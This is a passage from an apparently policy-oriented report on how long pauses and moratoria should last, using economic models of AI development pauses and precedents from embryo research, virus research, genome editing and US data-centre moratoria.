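### Pausing within a lead over rivals

A developer with rivals may not be able to wait as long as the risk alone would justify. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. The company must keep the danger of catastrophe in any month within a risk ceiling. It must also meet a deadline for each advance. It can take longer than it would at full speed, but by no more than its lead, or a rival could overtake it.

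In the model, operating the current AI system carries some risk every month, and training a stronger one adds another risk. A pause removes the training risk but leaves the operating risk, which falls as safety research accumulates.

Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If the leader stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan sets the ceiling on risk at roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe a month, shared between three leading companies. At full speed, the companies would exceed it from about month 13.

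A pause has to meet four requirements to keep both promises:

- It starts before the risk breaks the ceiling.
- The system that remains in use during the pause is itself under the ceiling.
- It lasts long enough for safety research to keep every later system under the ceiling.
- It ends within the lead.

These requirements can conflict. In one scenario, safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves, but half of what researchers learn on early systems stops being useful for the most advanced ones. A company that paused at the beginning would then need 35.5 months of safety research to keep its later systems under the ceiling, but its lead allows only 12. No other starting date works either, so no pause of this type can meet both requirements. In Gan's basic scenario, where knowledge keeps its value and productivity stays constant, the company would still need 17.2 months.

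A pause that fails this test may still be worth having. Even in the 35.5-month scenario, a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 30%. It fails the test because the risk would be too high in some later months. In the basic scenario, Gan also finds a way to keep both promises. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then resumes development with the greater computing power it has by then and puts everything it can spare into safety, but its customers would get no service until month 30.

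### Why Gan's best pause is all or nothing

When the only goal is to minimize total risk, Gan finds that either no pause or a pause that uses the whole lead does at least as well as any pause of intermediate length. This seems to contradict the simple model, where the best wait is usually somewhere in the middle.

The results differ because the models count different losses from waiting. In the simple model, each extra year brings a fixed loss of 10 and a shrinking benefit, so the loss eventually exceeds the benefit. In Gan's model, the loss from another month is the danger of operating the current system, which safety research also reduces. At the start of his basic scenario, a month of pausing prevents about 50 times as much risk as it adds. After a year, both amounts have fallen by almost two thirds, so the ratio is still about 50 to 1. If the first month is worthwhile, so is every later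 one until the lead runs out, and if the first month does more harm than good, so does every later one. When some knowledge loses its value as AI advances, a long pause can become worthwhile even though its first months were not, but an intermediate length still cannot be strictly the best.

The result therefore depends on leaving out losses that continue at a steady rate, such as lost services or the deaths that Bostrom counts. Counting such losses makes a difference in Gan's own figures for customers. His approach starts with a year of safety work, but if safety research is as productive as the basic scenario assumes, shortening that period to 7.5 months keeps both promises with the smallest loss. Customers then lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service, compared with 5.0% with the full 12 months.

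Anyone who claims that a pause needs to use the full lead should therefore state which effects they counted. The claim is strong if only safety matters. If delay has other drawbacks, the calculation has to include them, and a shorter pause may be better.

### The latest workable date for reviewing an agreement

A company's lead would matter less if its rivals agreed to pause too, but each would have to trust the others not to advance in secret. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that this becomes harder with time. He models a pause between two countries, one of them six months ahead in AI. Neither improves its AI systems during the pause, but both keep adding computing power, which he assumes doubles every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that breaks the agreement can therefore catch up.

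At the start, the country behind would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. By month 24 it would need only 5.7 months. As this time shrinks, the leader has less time to notice and respond, so inspectors have to watch more closely, which costs more. The agreement no longer holds once inspection costs more than either country gains from it. In the model, this happens in month 18.9, when the time needed to catch up falls below 6.9 months.

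That month is in effect the deadline for the first review, because by then the countries have to change the terms or expect the agreement to fail. Joint safety research that each side can verify would move the deadline to month 25.5, because it makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. Halving the cost of inspection would move it to month 31.8. If inspection cost twice as much as assumed, the agreement would be unworkable from the first day.

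All of these periods are much shorter than the five-year pause between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project proposes for 2035 to 2040. The comparison is rough because Gan's example uses invented values for what each country gains. The example also assumes that if the leader broke the agreement, the country behind would always have 12 months to respond. If that time shrank too, the latest workable date could come sooner. Gan also finds that more evenly matched countries have less time. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start.

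The explanation for why the time to respond to cheating shrinks is more reliable than the estimate of the exact month. It also suggests another remedy, limiting new data centres as well as new AI systems, which should keep an agreement workable for longer. Negotiators who leave computing power free to grow should schedule the first review early, while both sides still have time to respond.

### Inputs people can measure and inputs they guess

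All these calculations can be checked line by line, which makes them look more certain than they are. The inputs vary greatly in quality.

| Input | Where the number comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths during a delay | Population statistics | Measured |
| Growth of computing power | Records of AI training since the early 2010s | Measured for the past; its continuation is an assumption |
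| Lead over rivals | The AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year to catch up | Informed judgement |
| Probability of catastrophe | Forecasts and surveys | Guess, with wide disagreement |
| Speed at which safety research reduces risk | Worked out backwards from another forecast | Guess |
| Value of future lives and future years | Ethics | A choice, not a fact |

The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe is at the high end. Gan also cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. In the simple model with a learning rate of 0.5, a fifteenfold increase in the estimated risk, from 5% to 75%, lengthens the wait about fourfold, from 1.8 years to 7.2.

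The learning rate matters more, because it determines whether to wait at all, and a higher rate can make the best wait longer or shorter. Nobody has measured it for AI safety. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk. He derived this figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict regime of safety assessments would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If research were only half as productive, no rule could fulfil both of his promises. Forecasters estimating the effect of a particular waiting period for an AI model have to guess much the same quantity.

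Other fields have better data for choosing a time limit. Health authorities, for example, can use incubation data to work out how much risk each further day of quarantine removes. A time limit deserves more confidence when data of this kind support it.

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would let a regulator be cautious while giving up less service. In Gan's basic scenario, a regulator who can rule out only productivity below 69% of the assumed level can guarantee both promises by giving up 13% of five years' service. One who can rule out anything below the assumed level can guarantee them by giving up 4.1%. A regulator could start collecting this evidence during a first, short pause by running the same safety tests at the beginning and the end, and could use the result to set the length of the next pause.

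## Finding a basis in the science: moratoria in biology

Biologists and governments have stopped or limited risky research several times since the 1970s, so there are past cases to compare. One limit closely follows a natural event, but the length of most others depended on how soon people could agree on rules, which nobody had measured. Biology still seems a promising field for measured time limits, because scientists can observe how quickly embryos and infections develop.

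### Fourteen days for human embryos

British law forbids scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and many other countries have adopted the same limit. The rule limits how long each experiment may run but has no expiry date itself, so it isn't a moratorium. It is still the clearest example in biology of a time limit tied to a visible event.

That event is the appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the body's future head-to-tail axis. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the inquiry that proposed the limit to the British government. Its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) puts the streak at about 15 days after fertilisation and treats it as the beginning of the embryo's individual development. The committee wanted research to end before then, so it chose 14 days.

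The committee admitted that biology did not dictate this choice. Development is continuous, it wrote, and no single stage stands out as the point beyond which nobody should keep an embryo alive. It wanted a precise limit anyway, "in order to allay public anxiety". The people and organisations that gave evidence had proposed several others:

| Proposed limit | Event behind it | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
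| No research at all | None; the embryo is already human | Many who gave evidence |
| Start of implantation | The embryo begins to attach to the womb | Some groups |
| End of implantation | The embryo has finished attaching | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 days | None recorded in the committee's summary | British Medical Association |
| 17 days | The nervous system begins to form | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
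| 22 to 23 days, less a few days for safety | The neural tube, the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, begins to close | People who thought only the capacity for pain mattered |

The Warnock committee chose a limit between the extremes and noted that it suited those who favoured the end of implantation as the limit. Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos specifically for research. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) traces the choice of the primitive streak to a committee meeting on 9 November 1983.

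The 14-day limit predates that meeting. The Baker Institute (2022) traces it to a 1979 report for the US government on in vitro fertilisation, which suggested allowing research up to the 14th day. The American advisers cited the end of implantation rather than the primitive streak. Two groups thus reached the same number from different biological events, which suggests that two weeks appealed to them for reasons beyond the biology.

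Warnock later explained part of the 14-day limit's appeal. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14" and reports her denial that she had chosen the number at random. Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 Day Rule* adds that she preferred a number of days to a stage of development because inspectors could apply it consistently. An inspector can check the date of fertilisation in a laboratory's records, but two embryologists might disagree about whether a faint line of cells is a primitive streak.

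Parliament used both a developmental event and a number of days to limit embryo research in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. A discussion paper by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, explains that the Act bans keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days at the latest. An embryo that develops quickly therefore reaches the limit early, but a slow one gets no extra time. The rule resembles an end condition with a long-stop date, except that the date stops the research instead of allowing it.

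### Why reformers now want 28 or 30 days

For its first quarter-century, the 14-day limit on embryo research hardly restricted researchers, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory that long. That probably made the limit easier to accept. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 to 13 days, and laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, according to a 2026 briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics.

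People who want a longer limit argue that the research has become more valuable, and they tie the limit to events other than the appearance of the primitive streak. They don't dispute the Warnock Committee's date for the streak, which is still accepted. If embryologists had found that the streak appears on day 18, the committee's reasoning would have supported a limit of 17 days.

The UK's fertility regulator, the HFEA, has recommended that Parliament extend the limit on human embryo research to 28 days, as Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported. One reason for choosing 28 days is that scientists can study donated tissue from miscarriages and terminated pregnancies after about that point, according to 许 (2026), in *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*, an article in the newspaper China Science Daily. They have almost nothing to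 study between days 14 and 28, which is why this period is known as the "black box" of development.

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days. 许 explains that the two extra days would give scientists a better chance of seeing the last stages of neural tube closure. The Council's working group also considered 56 days, the usual boundary between embryo and fetus, by which time most of the main organs have formed. That limit would have let scientists study how organs interact and how alcohol or infection affects them, but members of the public who took part in the review were less supportive of it.

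In 1984 the start of neural tube closure was a reason to stop embryo research at that stage, since it might bring the embryo closer to feeling pain. Closure is the main reason to continue in 2026, because serious birth defects arise when it goes wrong. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, says that a 30-day embryo is still a long way from being able to feel pain. If he is right, the 1984 concern was too cautious, and a 30-day limit has a safety margin.

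The American bioethicist Ben Hurlbut objects that useful discoveries do not justify removing an ethical limit. He points out that society would not let a scientist destroy groups of neurons in a living person's brain, even if the person agreed and medicine would certainly benefit. Other critics worry about overturning a firm rule at all. Their worry has some force, since the limit came under serious pressure only once scientists could reach it, and better techniques could lead to a case for 56 days. The 28-day proposal is less open to this objection than the 30-day one, because it is based on the point at which researchers stop needing laboratory embryos.

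Under the Nuffield proposal, 30 days would be a ceiling. Applicants who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a limit for their particular project, and the regulator would make that limit a condition of the licence. A team studying an event on day 18 would have no reason to receive the full 30 days. Parliament would have to change the law, and it is unclear whether it will.

### Recombinant DNA and the value of a meeting date

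The embryo limit could follow a biological clock because it restricts the age of an embryo. A stop on a whole line of research has no such clock, and the four best-known cases turned out very differently:

| Stop | Length announced | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, from July 1974 | None, but a meeting was due early in 1975 | 7 months |
| Research making H5N1 flu more transmissible, from January 2012 | 60 days | 12 months, and a month longer in the US |
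| US funding for risky research on three kinds of virus, from October 2014 | None | 38 months |
| US funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, from May 2025 | At least until a new policy, due in 120 days | At least 16 months |

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would have joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories acknowledged that the dangers were possible rather than proven.

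The 1974 letter set no fixed length for the moratorium, which was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep recombinant DNA molecules from spreading. But the letter also called for an international meeting early the following year, which gave everyone a date to prepare for. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in late February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk, but that a few experiments should still wait.

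The second condition made this quick ending possible. Nobody had measured the hazards by February 1975, so a stop that depended on better evaluation alone might have continued for years. But scientists could design containment. They proposed weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, as well as physical barriers, and matched the level of containment to each type of experiment.

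It also helped that the people who had called for the stop organised the meeting and wanted to resume their research. Critics have long complained that this gave scientists too much control over the outcome, and that the meeting set aside wider questions such as biological weapons. Asilomar, often cited as a precedent for pausing AI, was quick partly because its agenda was narrow.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, did not issue formal guidelines until June 1976, 16 months after the meeting. If the 1974 letter had asked everyone to wait for government rules, the moratorium would have lasted almost two years instead of seven months. The guidelines have lasted half a century, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy covering all biohazards.

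### Sixty days that became a year

By 2011, separate teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board asked journals to withhold the details. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would stop such experiments for 60 days.

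In their letter, the researchers said they wanted the time to explain the benefits of the work and their safety measures at an international forum, and to let governments consider how to respond. They did not list the steps or say how long each would take. Sixty days was enough to hold a meeting, and the World Health Organization held one in Geneva on 16 and 17 February, four weeks into the moratorium. The participants recommended extending the moratorium because governments had not yet reviewed the conditions under which laboratories could do the work safely.

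The 60 days ended on 20 March, but research did not generally resume. The researchers ended the stop on 23 January 2013, writing in a letter that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. They told colleagues to keep waiting wherever the authorities had not settled their conditions for the work, including in the United States, where the health department adopted a framework for funding such research in February.

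In effect, a condition had replaced the fixed end date, and each country met it at its own pace. The original 60 days covered what the researchers could do themselves, but ending the moratorium depended on governments that had promised nothing. A 60-day moratorium may still have been easier for dozens of competing scientists to accept than an open-ended one. It would have been more honest to call the 60th day a review date, when they would report progress and decide whether to continue the moratorium.

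### Waiting for a US policy on risky viruses

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function studies, which give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The pause followed several accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including the possible exposure of staff to live anthrax. It covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It was to last until the government had adopted a new policy after a broad review, rather than for a set length of time.

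The government's biosecurity advisers took 19 months, including a long analysis of risks and benefits by outside consultants, and delivered their recommendations in May 2016. The White House published guidance based on them in January 2017, and the health department adopted its own review procedure on 19 December 2017, when the pause ended. Half of the pause's 38 months came after the advisers had finished. Anyone estimating the length of a similar pause should allow as much time for officials to adopt the advice as for experts to write it.

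The pause was also incomplete, because NIH granted exceptions to about half of the projects it had stopped. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that NIH also continued to fund gain-of-function work on SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH has disputed that the work met its definition of gain-of-function research. If the scope of a long moratorium is disputed, it can prevent less research than a shorter, clearly defined one.

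The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order signed on 5 May, gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the existing policy on risky biological research. It also called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was complete. It defined this research much more broadly than the government had in 2014.

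The order gives no reason for 120 days. It also sets deadlines of 90 days for new rules on screening orders of synthetic DNA and 180 days for a strategy on privately funded research. The policy that eventually followed uses 90, 120 and 180 days again for other tasks, such as creating a review board and issuing guidance. Administrative habit is a more likely explanation than all these tasks happening to need the same three periods.

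Officials missed the deadline of 2 September 2025. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order and more than ten months late. The delay was predictable, since earlier work on the policy had taken even longer. The review that ended in 2017 took over three years, and the next revision took more than two, from early 2022 to May 2024.

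Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised NIH on the policy until August 2025, told Britschgi that officials had no practical reason to miss the deadline. He had seen drafts, and said the arguments were mostly about how much the public should see and whether officials could grant exceptions. His account fits the earlier record. Officials can write a policy in four months, but they also need time to agree on it, and a deadline based on writing time doesn't account for that.

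### What happened while the policy was late

The suspension continued by default, and scientists who had reason to expect a wait of about four months faced a much longer one. NIH had suspended 40 projects in July 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Critics of gain-of-function research were unhappy too, because the list contained almost no research on viruses. They wanted the new policy to stop the projects that NIH had left running, but the delay let virologists whose work was not on the list carry on.

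It also left a gap in the rules. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, the day after the order. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether, until officials replaced the 2024 policy, the older policies still governed the research it was meant to cover. A government that suspends a rule while it writes a better one should say which rule applies in the meantime, especially if it is likely to miss its deadline.

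The new policy did not end the suspension, although the order had tied the suspension to the policy's completion. The US government now says it will last until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new review procedures. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which matches the mid-November start reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, but another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. The new review board should then aim to finish each case within 90 days. If the agencies and the board use all the time they have, a project that needs review could wait until mid-April 2027, almost two years after the order.

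The policy permanently prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including making a pathogen more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. The policy adopted in 2017, by contrast, let risky projects regain funding after a review. The two suspensions had nearly the same end condition, the adoption of a policy, which gave scientists little idea of whether to keep a laboratory ready.

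### Years for cloning: three to five, then four

Proposed moratoria on human cloning and inherited genetic changes are measured in years rather than days. They would bar the use of these techniques to make a child but usually let research continue, so scientists can keep learning from cells and animals in the meantime.

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for advice, and its June report, *Cloning Human Beings*, recommended a federal ban on creating a child this way. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and the commission considered the technique unsafe for the fetus and the future child. It also wanted time for public debate on the ethical objections.

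The commission recommended that the ban have a sunset clause of three to five years, so that Congress would have to revisit the question. An expert body was to report on the science and the ethics before the ban expired. The commission's reasons explain why there should be a review but not why it should come after three to five years, and the range could as easily have been two to six. Clinton proposed five years, but Congress never passed the ban.

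California passed a five-year ban on cloning a child, which was to expire at the end of 2002. It set up an advisory committee, which reported in January 2002, leaving legislators almost a year to act. In September they made the ban permanent. This is one of the few cases in which the people who set a limit used the time roughly as planned. It helped that the report was due well before the ban expired. Science had not settled the question, since the technique was still unsafe and many people would have opposed it even if it were safe.

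In July 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, recommended a permanent ban on cloning to produce children and a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for medical research. The council's report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, says the four years would allow more public debate, better evidence from animal research and a review of how the country regulates embryo research in general. It doesn't divide the four years among these purposes.

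The votes help explain why the proposal was for a moratorium, but not why the moratorium was to last four years. Of the 17 members who took a position, seven wanted a permanent ban on research cloning, three wanted a moratorium and seven wanted to allow the research under regulation. The first two groups could both support a temporary stop, which gave it a majority of ten, and members who wanted a permanent ban could still hope to win the argument later. Congress did not adopt this proposal either.

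### Five or ten years for heritable genome editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos. Any children they have could inherit the changes. The geneticist Eric Lander and 17 colleagues responded in *Nature* in March 2019 with *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, was among them.

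"Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing" (Nature, 2019) proposed that countries pledge to allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, and suggested about five years. This would give time to discuss the scientific and ethical issues and set up an international framework. After that, a country could allow such births only if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for perhaps two years, judged the use to be justified and found broad agreement among its people. A country that began consulting only after the first five years would probably have to wait at least seven years or so in total.

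The exact length matters less under this design, because the conditions would still prevent a sudden rush to use the technique if five years turned out to be too short. The words "perhaps" and "about" in the proposal also indicate that nobody had calculated the figures. A five-year moratorium starting in March 2019 would have ended in March 2024. Governments had not made the pledges by then, although the World Health Organization had published recommendations on governance in 2021.

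In May 2025 three organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing: the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies in the field. They argued that scientists do not have the tools to edit embryos safely and will not have them for at least another ten years. Editing can change DNA in the wrong place, or change only some of an embryo's cells, and such errors cannot be undone in the person who is born.

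The four-, five- and ten-year proposals therefore rest on different kinds of reasons. The four-year proposal was mainly meant to give one country time to debate and regulate, and the five-year proposal to give many countries that time. If the time needed for agreement were the only consideration, the five-year proposal should have been much longer, since even the US government was slow to settle its own policy on risky viruses. The ten-year proposal is the only one of the three that experiments could prove wrong, because it rests on a forecast about technology.

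A forecast of "at least" ten years supports a minimum wait, but doesn't show that editing will be safe in the eleventh year. A moratorium that lapsed automatically in 2035 would treat the earliest plausible date as the expected one. The moratorium's sponsors also have an interest in a long wait, because their members mostly develop treatments that patients cannot pass on to their children, and a disaster with edited babies could turn the public against those treatments too. The forecast may still be right, but this interest is a reason to ask for the evidence behind it.

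Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can already have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one, so few would lose much by waiting ten years instead of five. This strengthens the case for the longer wait. Supporters of research cloning, by contrast, hoped it would lead to treatments for many patients, and a longer moratorium would have delayed any such treatments.

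Nobody could base any of these lengths on full results in people, since some effects of an inherited change might appear only in middle age or in the next generation. But scientists can measure how often editing goes wrong in animals and laboratory embryos. The sponsors of the ten-year call could make their number much easier to judge by stating the error rates they would accept and how quickly the actual rates have been falling.

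## Settling a length by law or negotiation: land, seas and crops

The biologists who stopped their own experiments could decide when to resume them. A city that stops people from building on their land may have to defend the moratorium in court, and countries that share an ocean have to agree on how long theirs will last.

### California's steps from 45 days to two years

American cities and counties often pause one type of building while they rewrite their planning rules. Otherwise, developers would hurry to get permits before stricter rules arrived. California's statute, as published by FindLaw, lets a city or county impose such a pause in stages. The first ordinance lasts 45 days. After public notice and a hearing, the council may extend it by 10 months and 15 days, and then by one more year. Each step needs a four-fifths vote, and only two extensions are allowed.

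The period of 10 months and 15 days brings the total to a year. The first stage is short because a council can adopt the first ordinance with little notice, and the short term limits how long landowners are bound before they get a full hearing. The two-year maximum is harder to explain, since it is the same for a town changing one rule and a county rewriting its whole plan.

Ten days before each expiry, the council must publish a report on what it has done about the problem, which makes it harder to let the time pass unused. Courts also check the reasons for a stop. The statute requires a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. The small city of Huntington Park stopped new charter schools after receiving several inquiries about possible sites, but an appeal court ruled that inquiries were not enough to meet this test (Abbott & Kindermann, *Mere Inquiries About Potential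 Land Uses Is Insufficient*, 2019). To extend a stop on apartment buildings beyond the first 45 days, a council must also point to objective, written health or safety standards (California Attorney General, 2023).

### Thirty-two months at Lake Tahoe

The US Constitution requires governments to pay owners when they take private property. Landowners near Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, argued that a temporary ban on building, however short, was such a taking. The two states had given their joint planning agency 18 months to set environmental standards for the lake and another year to adopt a plan. The agency missed its deadlines and stopped development until the plan was ready, according to ELR's summary of *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Two consecutive moratoria lasted 32 months in total, from August 1981 to April 1984.

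The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the agency. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a moratorium's length is one of several factors in deciding whether owners deserve compensation. He said that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but a lower court had found that this agency reasonably needed 32 months. Stevens worried that if planners had to pay for every delay, they would rush their plans or stop using moratoria. He left fixed limits to state legislatures, some of which had already set them, from six months in Colorado to three years in Michigan. In a law review note, Dumas, then a law student, called the Court's refusal to set an outer limit wise.

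A council's lawyers can hardly ignore the Court's one-year mark, even though the Court did not calculate it. A moratorium that stays within a year avoids the extra suspicion, however much time the council's planners need.

The Tahoe agency used the time to write its plan, but a federal court blocked the plan almost immediately, and owners had to wait until 1987 for a new one. The dissenting justices counted this wait too and arrived at a total of nearly six years, the planning newsletter CP&DR reported. Planners who expect a lawsuit over their new rules should decide in advance what will apply while the court considers it.

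### Six to twelve months for data centres

Since 2025, many local governments have stopped new data centres, the large computer facilities that run AI and other online services. Residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise. In April 2026, 69 jurisdictions had active moratoria, most of them for six to 12 months, according to a tracker cited by Deseret News (2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to stop construction.

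Councils usually present these moratoria as study periods for writing rules on matters such as noise and distance from neighbouring buildings. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) found that they ran from 45 days to one year. Some are now longer. S&P Global (2026) reported an 18-month moratorium in Montgomery County, Maryland.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, gives one of the few explicit reasons for a specific length. Its guide *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends at least 180 days, so that officials have a meaningful opportunity to inform and involve residents. The guide bases the length on a task but does not divide the 180 days into steps. A Californian council could follow the advice only by extending its first ordinance.

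Many councils have needed more time than they first allowed:

- DeKalb County, Georgia, added 100 days in June 2026 so that residents and officials could review what would become the final proposal, according to WSB-TV's *DeKalb County extends data center moratorium another 100 days* (2026).
- Cherokee County, Georgia, more than doubled its moratorium in August. It still had no ordinance dedicated to data centres, as WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026) noted.
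- Baltimore County, Maryland, added a year in September, according to Bansil (2026), in *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*.
- Lake County, Florida, extended its moratorium through June 2027 to allow more time for rule-making, according to WFTV's *Lake County extends data center moratorium through June 2027* (2026).
- Bulloch County, Georgia, added another six months on 1 December, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026).

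DeKalb's extension is the easiest to defend, because the county had draft rules and a specific step left to complete. Morgan County, Illinois, seems to have made less progress when it added six months in October. WLDS's *Six Month Moratorium Extension for Data Centers* (2026) reports that its commissioners said they needed to hold public meetings, do more research and bring in experts. That is most of the work a first moratorium is supposed to cover. The commissioners were also waiting for the state legislature's November session, but that justified a delay of only a few weeks.

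Some moratoria have led to permanent limits. Groton, Connecticut, stopped data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500. St. Charles, Missouri, is among the places with a permanent ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Groton's higher threshold suggests that officials reconsidered the size limit during the year.

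Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that a moratorium works only if officials also gather data, make the industry more transparent and bring legislators, companies and residents together. Councils could show they are doing this by publishing progress reports like California's before each vote on an extension.

### How New York went from three years to one

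State legislators have proposed a much wider range of lengths. In March 2026, MultiState, which tracks state legislation, counted 14 bills in 11 states, with moratoria from three months in Illinois to four years in Vermont. Most of the bills were meant to give agencies time to study the effects on energy, water and local communities. The time needed for such studies is very unlikely to differ enough between states to explain this range.

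New York's first bill tied the length of its moratorium more closely to the work to be done. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2026), introduced in February, required a statewide environmental study with at least 120 days of public comment and hearings in nine regions. Officials could not finish the study in less than 18 months or issue new rules in less than three years. Permits could resume 90 days after the rules, so the moratorium would have lasted at least three years and three months, with no latest end date.

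Setting minimum times for the work was strange, because officials who finished early would still have had to wait. The bill gave the environmental study at least 18 months, but gave the state's utility regulator at most 18 months to report on electricity prices.

In June the legislature passed a one-year moratorium instead. According to King (2026) in *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*, Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the new bill a compromise after advocates had sought three years. His account and the longer moratorium in the February bill suggest that bargaining set the length.

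Instead of signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on 14 July that stopped state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The bill's threshold was 20 megawatts. The order has no fixed deadline, as Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) gave the length as up to one year, but that is only Hochul's estimate of how long the state's study will take.

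The estimate may be too short, since the February bill allowed at least 18 months for a similar study. The end condition is also weak, because permits could resume before anyone has turned the study's findings into rules. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the moratorium ends once the state utility department submits its final study and findings. The February bill left another 18 months for writing the rules, which was realistic judging by the US funding pause for virus research, half of which came after the advisers had finished their work.

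The state has started its study, but it is too early to judge how well it will use the time. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that legislators still wanted Hochul to sign their stricter bill in early December. Hodgson Russ predicted in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* that she would veto it by the end of the year.

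Maine chose to study data centres without stopping them. In April, its legislature passed an 18-month moratorium, during which a council would examine the effects on the grid, prices and the environment. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after legislators refused to exempt a project in the town of Jay, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Maine set up an advisory council anyway. A study alone may be enough where few developers are waiting to build. New York had a better reason to stop permits, because projects seeking almost 12 gigawatts of power were already waiting to connect to its grid.

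### A federal moratorium that would last until Congress passes other laws

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national moratorium on building AI data centres, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical House bill in June, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. The moratorium in the Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, has no end date. Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. Future data centres could not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, and nearby communities would need the power to reject them.

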